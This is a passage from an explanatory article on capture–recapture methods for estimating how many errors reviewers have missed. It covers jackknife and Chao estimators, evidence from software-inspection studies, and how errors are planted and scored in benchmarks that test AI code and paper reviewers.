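Both kinds of difference can occur in the same program and cancel out. If 25 flaws are easy for both reviewers, 25 are hard for both, 25 are easy only for A and 25 are easy only for B, with the same chances of 90% and 10%, both reviewers find 25 of the flaws and the estimate is exactly 100. HRDAG uses three or more lists so that the additional overlaps can help estimate how strongly the lists depend on each other.

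## Capture–recapture with several reviewers and errors of unequal difficulty

With more than two reviewers, the number who found each error gives some evidence of how much the errors differ in difficulty. If four equally good reviewers check a program whose errors are all equally easy to find, the number who find each error will cluster around an average. If many errors are found by all four reviewers and many others by only one, some errors must be easier to find than others.

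The data form a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each flaw and a column for each reviewer.

| Flaw | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Reviewer 4 | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes on starting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Adds up invoices wrongly | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Ignores time zones | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Fails on an empty file | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Slowly uses up memory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

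D is the number of different flaws found, f1 is the number that exactly one reviewer found, f2 is the number that exactly two found, and so on. Here D = 5, f1 = 2 and f2 = 1. A flaw that nobody found would have a row of zeros, but its row is missing because nobody knows the flaw exists. The number of missing rows is f0, so the total number of flaws is N = D + f0.

### Four models

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) describes four models from wildlife biology that suit inspections. All four assume that the reviewers work independently.

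| Model | Reviewers differ in skill | Errors differ in difficulty | Chance that reviewer i finds error j |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | no | no | p |
| Mt | yes | no | p(i) |
| Mh | no | yes | p(j) |
| Mth | yes | yes | p(i) × p(j) |

The t stands for time, because trappers catch more animals on some days than on others. In a review, each reviewer corresponds to a day of trapping. The h stands for heterogeneity. The two-reviewer formula belongs to Mt. Mth is closest to an ordinary review, but it assumes that a skilled reviewer is better at finding every kind of error, so it cannot describe specialists. Biologists also model animals that learn to seek out or avoid traps. Briand and colleagues leave those models out because they depend on the order of the captures, and there is no such order when reviewers work separately.

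Take again the program with 50 easy and 50 hard flaws, which each reviewer has a 90% and a 10% chance of finding. On average, four reviewers get these results:

| Number of reviewers who find the flaw | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy flaws | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 14.6 | 32.8 |
| Hard flaws | 32.8 | 14.6 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| All flaws | 32.8 | 14.8 | 4.9 | 14.8 | 32.8 |

The reviewers find about 67 different flaws and miss 33. The models M0 and Mt, which assume that every flaw is equally hard to find, also estimate a total of about 67, so by their estimate almost none remain.

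### The jackknife

Burnham and Overton's *Estimation of the size of a closed population when capture probabilities vary* (1978) developed an estimator for Mh that requires no particular distribution of difficulty. The estimator is based on the jackknife, a general technique that repeats a calculation with part of the data left out and uses the change to correct the result.

Here the part left out is one reviewer. Without that reviewer, the group loses the errors that only they found. Averaged over the k reviewers, the loss is f1/k, so k − 1 reviewers would have found D − f1/k errors. In the example this is 67.2 − 3.7 = 63.5. Now suppose that the number missed is proportional to 1/k, so that k reviewers find N − c/k errors and k − 1 reviewers find N − c/(k − 1), for some constant c. Multiplying the first count by k and the second by k − 1, then subtracting, removes c and leaves N:

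N ≈ k × D − (k − 1) × (D − f1/k) = D + f1 × (k − 1)/k

In the example, this gives 67.2 + 14.8 × 3/4, or about 78. That is better than 67 but still well short of 100, because the number missed falls more slowly than 1/k. If it fell as fast as 1/k, going from three reviewers to four would cut it by a quarter. It falls by only a tenth, from 36.5 to 32.8, because a fourth reviewer finds only one in ten of the remaining hard flaws.

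If each of k reviewers finds an error with probability p, the jackknife adds (k − 1) × p / (1 − p) times the number of errors they all missed. With four reviewers, this correction is exactly right if p is 25%, too small if the errors are harder to find, and too large if they are easier.

Higher-order jackknives also use f2, f3 and so on. The second-order jackknife, which adds a 1/k² term to the assumed pattern, gives 84 in the example. *Robust Estimation of Population Size When Capture Probabilities Vary Among Animals* (Burnham and Overton, 1979) gives a procedure for choosing which order to use.

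### Chao's lower bound

Anne Chao's estimator also starts from the errors that few reviewers found, but it comes with a guarantee about its direction. To see why, first suppose that every error has the same detection probability p, and write r for the odds p/(1 − p). On average, the counts are then related by:

f1 = k × r × f0

f2 = k(k − 1)/2 × r² × f0

Squaring the first equation and dividing by the second removes r, which nobody knows:

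f0 = (k − 1)/k × f1² / (2 × f2)

If errors differ in difficulty, r and r² in these equations become averages over the missed errors. The average of the squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so the formula gives either the right number of missed errors or too few. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, prove this with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a more general form of this fact about averages. If f2 is zero, they replace f1² / (2 × f2) with f1 × (f1 − 1)/2.

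The better-known version leaves out the factor (k − 1)/k:

N ≥ D + f1² / (2 × f2)

Chao (1987), in *Estimating the Population Size for Capture-Recapture Data with Unequal Catchability*, derived it for many samples and small detection probabilities, and recommended at least five samples. With four reviewers the factor matters, since in the example the simple version gives about 90 and the exact version about 84.

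Both are below 100 because the easy flaws inflate f2. Of the 4.9 flaws that exactly two reviewers found, half are easy ones that the other two happened to miss. Without the easy flaws, the exact formula would give the right number of missed hard flaws. Including them doubles f2, so the formula gives only about half that number.

The table below compares the estimates for other gaps between easy and hard, with four reviewers and 100 flaws in every row.

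| Chance of finding an easy / hard flaw | Found | Equal difficulty | Jackknife | Chao, simple | Chao, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 94 | 100 | 113 | 102 | 100 |
| 70% / 30% | 88 | 91 | 106 | 99 | 96 |
| 80% / 20% | 79 | 81 | 96 | 95 | 91 |
| 90% / 10% | 67 | 67 | 78 | 90 | 84 |

In the first row the simple version goes slightly over 100, so with few reviewers only the exact version is a lower bound. That bound holds only on average, so a particular set of counts can still give an estimate above the real total.

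This happened with Edinburgh's taxis, which Chao used as a test because their real number, 420, was known. An earlier researcher's records of sightings provide 14 sets of five samples each. The jackknife estimates run from 192 to 407, all too low. Chao's run from 253 to 691 and are closer on average, but five are above 420. The estimate of 691 comes from 78 taxis seen once and only 5 seen twice. If two of those 78 had been seen a second time, the estimate would have been 496. A review in which only a few errors appear on exactly two lists gives an equally unstable estimate.

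### Fitting a curve or modelling the overlaps

Claes Wohlin and Per Runeson proposed a graphical alternative, the detection profile method. They sort the errors by the number of reviewers who found each one, from most to fewest, and plot that number against the error's place in the list. They then fit an exponentially falling curve and extend it to the right. The estimated total is the last place at which the curve is at least 0.5 reviewers.

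The estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Briand, El Emam and Freimut (1998), in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, describe an inspection in which the reviewers found 13 of 15 defects, each at least twice. The exponential curve falls so slowly there that it reaches 0.5 only at about 28 defects. They propose using the curve only if f1 is at least as large as f2, f2 at least as large as f3, and so on, and otherwise fitting a straight line. In the running example, with counts rounded to whole flaws, the curve gives a total of 102 and the line gives 78. Their rule would choose the line, although the curve happens to be nearly right.

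Log-linear models also use information about which reviewers found each error. With three reviewers, there are seven groups of found errors (those that only the first reviewer found, those that only the first and second found, and so on) and an eighth group that nobody found. In the model, the logarithm of each group's expected size is the sum of a constant, a term for each reviewer, a term for each pair, and a term for all three together. The pair terms allow two reviewers' findings to overlap more or less than those of independent reviewers would.

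That makes eight terms to estimate from seven counts, so something has to be assumed. The usual choice is to set the last term to zero. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, explain what this means for three lists: the first two are associated just as strongly among the cases on the third list as among the cases missing from it. Write n110 for the number of errors that the first two reviewers found and the third missed, and likewise for the other groups. The estimated number missed is then:

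n000 = n111 × n100 × n010 × n001 / (n110 × n101 × n011)

With more reviewers, the assumption concerns ratios of such associations, which are hard to relate to anything reviewers do. It can also make the estimate badly wrong. In the running example, two reviewers together miss 41 flaws, but the estimate is 2. Three miss 36.5, and the estimate is also 36.5, a coincidence due to the symmetry of 90% and 10%. Four miss 33, and the estimate is about 3,700.

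Analysts often set more terms to zero, such as all those for three or more reviewers, because estimates with fewer terms vary less by chance. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues warn that if the omitted terms matter, the estimated total can be wrong by any amount. The data can provide evidence against these extra restrictions but can't test the assumption about the missing group.

### The same counts from different totals

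Suppose the program also has 200 flaws that none of the four reviewers could ever find, perhaps because they lack the specialist knowledge. The true total rises from 100 to 300. But each new flaw would have a row of zeros, which the table leaves out, so D, f1, f2 and every estimate stay the same.

*Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) shows that even if every animal can be caught, different mixtures of easy-to-catch and hard-to-catch animals can produce the same counts and imply different totals. Biologists' usual answer, that they are only estimating the animals it is possible to catch, therefore does not solve the problem.

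The running example can show this too. Consider a second program with 240 flaws. Every reviewer finds 14 of them, each reviewer has a five in six chance of finding each of another 38, and the remaining 188 are very hard, with a chance of only 2%. The average results for four reviewers are:

| Number of reviewers who find the flaw | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program with 100 flaws | 32.8 | 14.8 | 4.9 | 14.8 | 32.8 |
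| Program with 240 flaws | 173.4 | 14.7 | 4.8 | 14.7 | 32.3 |

The numbers of found flaws differ slightly only because the second program's flaw counts are rounded to whole numbers. Without rounding, the averages would match exactly, even though one group of reviewers missed 33 flaws and the other missed 173. Making the hardest flaws even harder to find and more numerous would raise the total without limit.

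Four reviewers provide only four counts, f1 to f4, while a distribution of difficulty can have any number of levels, so different distributions can produce the same counts. With more reviewers, the counts for these two programs would differ, but other pairs of programs would still match. *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) concludes that even very large samples do not allow an analyst to choose between reasonable models. In one of its examples, two distributions give exactly the same expected counts over six sampling occasions, although every animal has at least a 5% chance of being caught at some point. One distribution implies 22 unseen animals for every 100 found, and the other implies 15. In another example, two standard distributions give almost identical counts over five occasions but imply 83 and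 156 unseen animals for every 100 found.

A quantity is nonidentifiable if different values of it lead to the same distribution of data. An assumption about the distribution of difficulty can make the total identifiable. For example, an analyst who assumes exactly two levels of difficulty needs at least four reviewers, according to a condition given by Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues. That analyst would get the right answer of 100 for the first program, but would also get about 100 for the second. Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006) answered Link in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models* with a criterion for finding families of distributions within which the total is identifiable. Link replied that the problem returns when the analyst has to choose between such families, as Mao (2008) recounts in *On the Nonidentifiability of Population Sizes*.

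The choice of assumption can change the estimate by more than the margin of error. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues analysed four lists of civilians killed in the Kosovo war, with 4,400 names between them. Setting the highest-order log-linear term to zero gives an estimate of 16,941 deaths. Assuming that two of the lists, both from refugee interviews, are independent gives 9,691, with a 95% interval from 8,074 to 11,308. They prefer the second assumption because the two organisations interviewed in similar places and did not try to include or exclude each other's witnesses. When they test it by making the odds of being on one list 30% lower for people missing from the other, the estimate rises to 12,942, above the original interval.

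They advise choosing the assumption from knowledge of how the lists came about and publishing no estimate if no assumption can be justified. A software team might also use its own history. In *Empirical Interval Estimates for the Defect Content After an Inspection*, Padberg bases estimates on past inspections of comparable documents, whose defect totals have become approximately known through later development and use. This replaces an assumption about difficulty with the assumption that the new document resembles the old ones.

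### Using the lower bound

Chao's lower bound needs no assumption about how difficulty is distributed. It stays at 84 even with the 200 flaws that nobody could find, which is still below the true total. In the second program, the bound is also below 240.

A lower bound on the number of flaws can justify more review but not stopping. If the program has at least 84 flaws and the reviewers have found 67, then at least 17 remain, and the reviewers have found at most 80%. A team that requires 90% should therefore continue, but one that requires 70% can't tell from the bound whether it has found enough, since the true share could be above or below 70%.

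The estimated bound varies by chance, so a careful team would use the lower end of a confidence interval. Chao's method gives a 95% interval of about 73 to 147 around the simple estimate of 90. The team can then safely claim that at least 6 flaws remain, a modest number but well higher than the M0 estimate of almost none.

The bound also depends on Mh's other assumptions. In the running example, five false alarms, each on only one list, would raise the exact version from 84 to 102, above the true total. Differences in skill between reviewers also raise the bound, though often only slightly. For the two reviewers who found 30 and 24 of 40 equally easy errors, it is 40.5. Specialists raise it much more. For the security and arithmetic specialists, it is 278 when the true total is 100.

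Using more of the counts can raise the bound. For the first program, 100 is the smallest total that fits f1 to f4 exactly. Farcomeni and Tardella (2012), in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, show that one kind of maximum likelihood estimate converges to the sharpest lower bound the data can provide. It would also be about 100 for the program with 240 flaws, so it is a lower bound even though it may look like an estimate of the total.

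An upper limit requires a further assumption. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) assumes that the highest-order log-linear term lies within a chosen distance δ of zero and calculates the resulting range of totals. In the simplest case, a δ of 0.7 means that the number missed could be anywhere from about half to about twice the original estimate. The analyst must still justify the choice of δ.

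Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, suggest estimating only the number of population members whose chance of being found at least once is above some threshold. They show that this has a lower expected error than trying to estimate the whole population. For a software team, that would mean estimating the number of flaws that a review of this kind has a reasonable chance of finding. The threshold does not remove the ambiguity, though. With four reviewers and a threshold of 20%, all 100 flaws in the first program qualify but only 52 of the 240 in the second do, although reviews of the two programs give almost the same results.

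## How accurate the estimates were in software inspections

In a software inspection, several people separately read the same requirements document, design or piece of code and list its defects, as errors are usually called in this field. The team then decides whether to pass the document to the next stage of development or inspect it again. El-Emam and Laitenberger cite a literature review in which inspections found, on average, only 57% of the defects in code and design documents, so a second inspection could often find many more.

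Without an estimate of what remains, a team can compare its defect count with the company's average. An unusually high count suggests a poor document, and an unusually low one suggests a poor inspection. However, Briand and colleagues point out that a poor inspection of a poor document can produce an ordinary count, so the document passes. If the company sets a minimum and a maximum count, inspectors are also tempted to stop once they reach a passing number. Many teams avoid the question of what remains by never inspecting anything twice. In a survey at Hewlett-Packard, over half of respondents had never reinspected anything.

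Eick and colleagues at Bell Labs brought capture–recapture to inspections in *Estimating Software Fault Content Before Coding* (1992). They used the model Mt, in which inspectors differ in skill but all defects are equally hard to find. Nobody knew how many defects the designs contained, so the researchers asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors said yes. This is weak evidence, since inspectors who have missed the hard defects will also find a low estimate plausible.

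### Tests against a known total

Briand and colleagues could compare the estimates with a known number of defects. They used two experiments from 1994 and 1995 in which professional developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center inspected requirements documents for a cash machine, a parking garage and satellite ground software. Each document contained 15 to 29 defects, which were real mistakes made during its development that the experimenters had put back in. Because the documents changed a little between the experiments, Briand and colleagues counted them as eight documents, each with six to eight inspectors.

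The study formed every possible team of a given size (six inspectors make 20 different teams of three) and compared each team's estimate with the known total. With small teams, the median estimates were far too low:

| Inspectors | M0 (equal skill, equal difficulty) | Mt (unequal skill) | Jackknife (unequal difficulty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −36% | −45% | −52% |
| 3 | −28% | −34% | −28% |

With four or more inspectors, the estimators that allow for unequal difficulty had median errors of 5% to 16%. The study set 20% as the largest acceptable median error, so it recommended at least four inspectors and the jackknife. A single team's estimate could still be far from the true number of defects, because the jackknife's results varied considerably from team to team. The number of defects in the document had less effect on accuracy, which improved little beyond 12 defects.

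Chao's estimators had median errors closer to zero, but their estimates were occasionally far too high. With three inspectors, the highest estimate from any method was 15 times the true number. Chao's estimator for unequal difficulty also gave no estimate for 12.8% of the teams with two or three inspectors and 3.9% of the larger teams, because it divides by the number of defects that exactly two inspectors found, which was sometimes zero. The jackknife gave none for only 0.5% of the small teams and always gave one for the larger teams.

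The main cause of the low estimates is that defects differ in difficulty, and two or three inspectors mostly find the same easy ones. A fourth or fifth inspector is likely to find a few hard defects that nobody else has found, and these single finds raise the estimate. The comparison of models supports this explanation. For teams of four and five, allowing for differences in difficulty reduced the error, while allowing for differences in skill as well brought no significant further gain. (The inspectors were all professionals, so skill may matter more in teams that include beginners.)

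Scaling up the estimates did not work, because they were not all too low by a similar amount. Briand and colleagues corrected each document's estimates by the median error on the other documents. For two inspectors using the jackknife, this roughly doubled each estimate, which multiplied the variance by 3.7. Estimates that had been very low were still too low, and those that had been about right were now too high.

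Other studies found overestimates as well as underestimates. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, got low estimates for a text with 38 planted spelling and grammar errors. But when Runeson and Wohlin later tested the model Mt on programs in which the inspectors had found nearly every defect, the estimates were too high. Vander Wiel and Votta (1993), in *Assessing software designs using capture-recapture methods*, simulated five inspectors reviewing designs with 100 defects, and the jackknife estimates were often far too high. The jackknife can err in either direction because its correction is too small for defects that are hard to find and too large for easier ones.

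### Whether two inspectors can decide

Many code inspections have only two inspectors, which is too few by the standard of Briand and colleagues. El-Emam and Laitenberger disagreed with that standard because a wrong estimate can still lead to the right decision. They simulated 1,000 inspections for each of 48 combinations of defect difficulty and inspector skill. They then counted how often the estimate led to the right decision when the company wanted to find at least 57% of the defects.

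The table shows five of the 48 combinations, with the two inspectors equally skilled in each. The estimates come from Chapman's formula.

| Chance that an inspector finds a defect | Share the pair finds, on average | Right decision if always passing | Right decision using the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| 45% | 70% | 91% | 82% |
| 30% | 51% | 19% | 43% |
| 12% | 23% | 0% | 60% |
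| 72% for 10 defects, 8% for 20 | 41% | 0.3% | 2% |

In the last row, the pair finds about 12 of the 30 defects, most of them easy to find. The typical estimate is 14, so the team concludes that it has found nearly everything and passes the document.

The 60% in the row above is less impressive than it looks, because the team's decision depends largely on whether both inspectors happened to notice the same defect. Inspectors this weak usually find no defects in common. If they find 3 and 4 defects and share none, Chapman's formula gives a total of 19, and the team rightly inspects again. If they share one, the formula gives 9, and the team wrongly moves on.

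With two inspectors, using the jackknife was no better than passing every document in any of the 48 combinations. The jackknife adds half the number of defects that only one inspector found to the number found, so the estimated total can never be more than one and a half times the number found. The estimated share of defects found is therefore always at least 67%, which is above the threshold of 57%.

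El-Emam and Laitenberger recommend Chapman's formula because it usually does better than always passing, which is what most companies do. Averaged over the 48 combinations, the formula led to the right decision 47% of the time at the 57% threshold, compared with 24% for always passing. But always inspecting again would have been right 76% of the time. These averages depend on the combinations chosen, and in most of them the pair found too few defects to pass. The comparison also leaves out the time reinspection takes. Still, a team with good reason to think its inspectors are weak would do better to inspect again than to rely on the estimate. El-Emam and Laitenberger call their results "not fully satisfying", partly because the method's right decisions sometimes result from bias and imprecision.

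### Larger teams, intervals and software testing

*The effect of the number of inspectors on the defect estimates* (Walia, Carver and Nagappan, 2008) used data from 73 inspectors, far more than earlier studies, to work out how many inspectors are needed for an estimate within 5% to 20% of the actual number of defects. It also found that sample-coverage estimators, which start by estimating how much of the total chance of detection belongs to the defects already found, suited inspections better than the jackknife. *Investigation of the Effect of the Number of Inspectors*, which varied both the number and the type of inspectors, also favoured sample-coverage estimators and found that they needed the fewest inspectors for an accurate estimate.

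Most of this research judged single estimates, but a team deciding whether to inspect again also needs to know how uncertain its estimate is. *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections* (Thelin, Petersson and Runeson, 2002) used data from two inspection experiments to examine intervals based on the log-normal distribution. The lower end of such an interval cannot fall below the number of defects already found, and the upper end lies further from the estimate than the lower end does. The study confirmed an earlier one that had favoured the jackknife, and identified when the intervals can be trusted.

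Testers run a program instead of reading it, but their lists of faults overlap as reviewers' lists do. In *Estimating Fault Numbers Remaining After Testing*, Roper (2013) applied a range of capture–recapture models to data from two studies of testing and a larger public project. The estimates were generally most accurate when different testers had used different techniques and found diverse faults, which fits Schwarz's advice to use different methods for different samples. The results also depended strongly on the pattern of faults found.

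### Known defects and natural ones

In all the inspection experiments with a known total, people had planted the defects or put old ones back. Restoring real defects, as in the NASA documents, avoids having to invent believable ones. But somebody has already found the restored defects, so the hardest are probably missing. A study that counts only listed defects tests how well the method estimates the number of defects people can find. A new document may also have defects that nobody would find, so estimates for it could fall further short of the true total.

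*Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects* (Walia and Carver, 2008) used requirements documents that students had written for their own software projects, with the defects they had made by accident. The documents went through two inspections. The estimates were too low after the first, as in most earlier studies, but too high after the second. Walia and Carver still considered them useful for deciding whether to inspect again.

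The low estimates after one inspection suggest that the usual pattern does not occur only when errors are planted. The high estimates after two inspections are harder to interpret because nobody has a complete list of naturally occurring defects. An estimate that exceeds the number of known defects may be too high, or it may correctly include some that nobody has found.

### Asking the inspectors

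A much simpler method is to ask an inspector what share of the defects they think they found. If an inspector reports 15 defects and thinks this is 75% of them, the estimated total is 20. This method needs only one inspector, so there are no lists to compare.

El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich (1999), in *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections*, tried it with 30 professional engineers at Bosch Telecom. Each engineer worked through one of three pieces of code with a checklist, then guessed what percentage of its defects they had found. The pieces had 8 to 11 known defects, mostly planted. (When engineers found genuine defects that nobody had planted, the researchers added them to the list.)

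The totals based on the engineers' guesses had a median error of zero, and the middle half of the errors ran from −25% to +21%. That median was much better than the estimators' median with two or three inspectors in the NASA data, although no more than about half of the guesses came within 20% of the true total. More experienced engineers did not guess noticeably better. Decisions based on the guesses were almost never worse than always passing the code, and were often better when the company's standard was strict.

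The comparison with capture–recapture is indirect, because the study did not apply both methods to the same inspections. El Emam and colleagues also acknowledge that the planted defects may have been easier to find than natural ones. And inspectors could get a median error near zero without any insight into the code they inspected, just by naming the share of defects that people usually find. There is some evidence of such insight, though. In an earlier study by Richard Selby, code readers' estimates of how well they had done had a correlation of 0.79 with the share of faults they had found.

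A guess is also easy to manipulate, because nobody can check the reasoning behind it and a team that is behind schedule has a reason to claim that it found nearly everything. El Emam and colleagues therefore recommend guesses as a starting point for companies that have no other method, or as an input to a statistical model.

### How far the method is used

About ten years after the Bell Labs work, Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues reviewed the literature in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Most of the software research consisted of evaluations, most of which recommended the jackknife, and they called for more experience of applying the method. In *Defect Content Estimation for Inspections*, Padberg (2002) cited Briand and colleagues and called the existing estimates "far too unreliable". The two views rest partly on the same evidence, since Padberg's alternative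 also used data from the NASA experiments.

El-Emam and Laitenberger mention a few industrial uses from the 1990s, in telecommunications projects and at a German insurance company, which used the curve-fitting method. Published accounts of software teams using capture–recapture in inspections since 2020 are hard to find. Cost may be one reason, because in an experiment that El-Emam and Laitenberger describe, teams of four found only slightly more defects in code than teams of two. A company that added two inspectors to get a usable estimate would therefore be paying mainly for the estimate.

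## How errors are made, inserted and scored

Anyone who plants errors has to make them, check that they work and decide which reviewer comments count as finding one. These decisions affect the measured miss rate, so two careful tests of the same reviewer can give quite different results.

### Where the errors come from

The easiest method is to apply a fixed rewriting rule, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. A computer can apply the rule thousands of times, each time producing a mutant, a copy of the program with one small change. Most errors made this way are slips in a single symbol. Many are too easy to notice, and too few reflect a misunderstanding of what the program should do.

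*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 AI reviewers on small hardware designs, written in the code engineers use to describe chips. The main test has 114 designs, each in a correct and a buggy version. A reviewer sees the specification and one version, and must judge without running it whether the design is correct. Of the 114 bugs, 97 are mistakes that language models made when writing the code, and engineers inserted the other 17 by hand. 42 of the designs also had a mutant, a version with a bug made by applying a rule. In 504 judgements of each kind, reviewers missed the real bug 28 times and the mutant 9 times. Misses also varied with the rule. In a slightly larger set, reviewers missed 5% of the mutants in which the two outcomes of a condition had been switched, but none of those with a swapped logical operator.

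Experts who insert errors by hand can imitate real misunderstandings, but they work slowly, and their errors may still be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

Another option is to restore errors that people once found and fixed, as in the NASA requirements documents, but this leaves out the errors that nobody found. In the earlier example of a program with 50 easy and 50 hard flaws, each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding an easy flaw and a 10% chance of finding a hard one. Suppose one reviewer found 45 easy flaws and 5 hard ones. If those 50 are restored, the next reviewer will find about 41 of them, or 82%, but only 50% of all the flaws. If the restored flaws were planted in a similar program with 100 flaws of its own, the reviewer would find 50 of those 100, and the estimate would be 50 / 0.82, or 61. The two-reviewer method gave the same wrong answer because it also relies on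 what an earlier reviewer found. Mahmud's 97 real bugs have a similar bias, because they all made a design fail its tests.

Language models can also write the errors. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to rewrite passages in 257 AI conference papers so that each passage contradicted a point the paper had made, which produced 1,164 errors. In one, the model dropped a scaling factor from an equation, although the paper's text still described it. A reviewer can find such an error by comparing two passages. This method will rarely produce a wrong assumption that runs consistently through a whole paper, which a reviewer couldn't find by comparing passages.

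The last option is to delete something the reader needs, such as a definition, a control group or a program's check for empty files. Nothing left on the page is wrong, so the reviewer has to know what should be there. Deletions therefore tend to be too hard to find, unless a leftover reference to the missing passage reveals them. They are also harder to score, because a reader who can fill the gap from general knowledge may reasonably not count it as an error.

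### Keeping only the errors that a checker misses

To keep a test from being too easy, its developers may try the candidate errors on a checker, often an AI model, and keep only those it misses. The measured miss rate then depends partly on this selection. In the example, a checker with the same chance of finding each flaw as the reviewers would miss 5 easy flaws and 45 hard ones. A new reviewer would find about 9 of those 50, so the miss rate would be 82% instead of 50%, although the reviewer is no worse. Using the selected flaws in the seeding formula would give an estimate of 50 / 0.18, or about 278 flaws, for a program with 100 natural flaws.

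The size of the effect depends on how similar the checker and the reviewer are. With a for the checker's chance of finding a particular error and b for the reviewer's, and assuming they work independently, the reviewer's detection rate on the errors that remain is:

mean(b) − cov(a, b) / (1 − mean(a))

In the example this is 0.5 − 0.16/0.5 = 0.18. If the errors that are hard for the checker are no harder than average for the reviewer, the covariance is zero and the selection does no harm. If a developer uses one AI model to select errors and then uses those errors to compare several models, the test will probably be unfair to the selecting model and closely related models.

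Mahmud made a harder test from the 22 designs on which at least 6 of the 12 reviewers had misjudged one of the two versions. The reviewers missed 4.3% of the bugs across all 114 designs, and his figures imply that they missed 11.7% on the 22 hard ones. Mahmud intends the harder test for future models and warns that it gives a biased picture of the 12 models he used to select the designs.

Developers can correct the bias if they keep the rejected errors. Suppose the checker catches half of the candidates, and the reviewer finds 18% of the errors the checker missed and 82% of a random sample of those it caught. The two groups are the same size, so averaging the two rates gives the reviewer's rate on the original set, 50%.

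### Checking the errors before use

An edit does not always create an error. Mahmud kept a pair of designs only if the correct version passed a simulation test and the buggy one failed it. Even so, 6 of the "buggy" designs in the first 120 pairs turned out, on closer inspection, to work properly. They had failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Reviewers called these designs correct 59 times out of 72, and the scoring counted each of those answers as a miss. Removing the six pairs halved the number of misses and lowered the miss rate from 8.2% to 4.3%. Most reviewers had also seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one code generator, and that pattern disappeared once the pairs were removed.

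No simulation can test a change to a written argument. If someone alters a number that appears only once in a paper, there may be nothing else in the paper that contradicts it, and a reviewer then could not notice the error. Whoever plants an error should therefore be able to point to the evidence that shows it is wrong.

The edit must also leave no traces. Mahmud removed file names and comments that hinted at the answer, and dropped eight candidates whose specification or code revealed it. Teo and colleagues point out that an AI system with internet access could look up the original paper and compare the two texts.

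Clumsy wording can also show that an error was planted. Teo and colleagues had human raters judge 50 of the planted errors on a five-point scale, both for whether the text flowed from one sentence to the next and for whether it sounded obviously AI-generated. The raters found that 34% did not flow and 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. With only 50 items, the exact 95% intervals are about 21% to 49% and 2% to 19%.

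Teo and colleagues conclude that their planted errors are probably easier to find than genuine ones. That is plausible, but the audit covered only altered passages, so it's unclear how many untouched passages the raters would also have found disjointed. Comparing how often reviewers catch awkward and smooth errors would show more directly how much the awkwardness helps.

### How many errors, and how serious

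Teo and colleagues put one error in each copy of a paper, which keeps the discovery of one error from affecting the search for others. If a copy has several errors, a reviewer who finds the first may grow suspicious and read more closely, or decide that the paper is hopeless and stop. An AI system can review five copies of the same paper without remembering the others, but a person can't, so tests on people need either more people or several errors per copy.

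Several errors in one paper also provide less information than the same number in separate papers, because a dense paper or a tired reviewer affects them all. Suppose someone plants 10 errors in each of 10 papers, and the results for two errors in the same paper have a correlation of 0.1. This multiplies the variance of the measured miss rate by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9, so the 100 errors provide as much information as about 53 independent ones. Spreading the errors across separate copies of one paper has the same problem if the paper itself is hard to review.

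The mix of serious and minor errors can matter even more. At first, Teo and colleagues let GPT-4.1 contradict randomly chosen sentences, and it sometimes changed a claim in the abstract and sometimes a minor technical detail. They then had another model map how the statements in each paper supported one another, and graded each error by its distance from a main claim. Their own AI reviewing system, running four reviews per paper, gave these results:

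| Steps from a main claim | Errors found | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% |
| 1 | 47% | 53% |
| 2 | 32% | 68% |
| 4 | 21% | 79% |
| All errors | 41% | 59% |

The overall miss rate of 59% applies only to this mix of errors. It would be lower if more of the errors were in main claims, so reporting each level separately is safer. Papers usually repeat their main claims in several places, which gives a reviewer more chances to notice a contradiction, so a low miss rate for main claims does not prove that the system recognises what is important.

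### What counts as finding an error

If a planted error is in the proof of a lemma and a reviewer writes that the proof is unconvincing, it isn't obvious whether the reviewer has found the error. Teo and colleagues met a case like this when they tested AI reviewers on 211 papers that had been withdrawn because of real mistakes. One withdrawal notice cited a flaw in Lemma 9, and the AI review said the correctness of Lemmas 7 and 9 was "not convincingly established".

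One system found 16% of the mistakes under a strict rule that required exactly the same problem, and 26% under a lenient rule that accepted a similar one. The choice of rule also changed which of two rival systems did better. The AI Reviewer led AgentReview by 9.0% to 5.7% under the strict rule but trailed it by 13.7% to 18.5% under the lenient one.

A lenient matching rule rewards long reviews full of vague complaints, since some will match an error by chance. To measure this, a tester can compare comments on an unaltered paper with the errors that would have been planted in it, so any match must be accidental. Teo and colleagues did this with 26 papers and 130 errors, using AI models as judges. GPT-4.1 wrongly accepted 7% of the matches when it judged detailed outlines of the papers. In one case it credited an outline with noticing a missing scaling factor, although the factor was still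 in the equation and the outline had only criticised how the paper used it.

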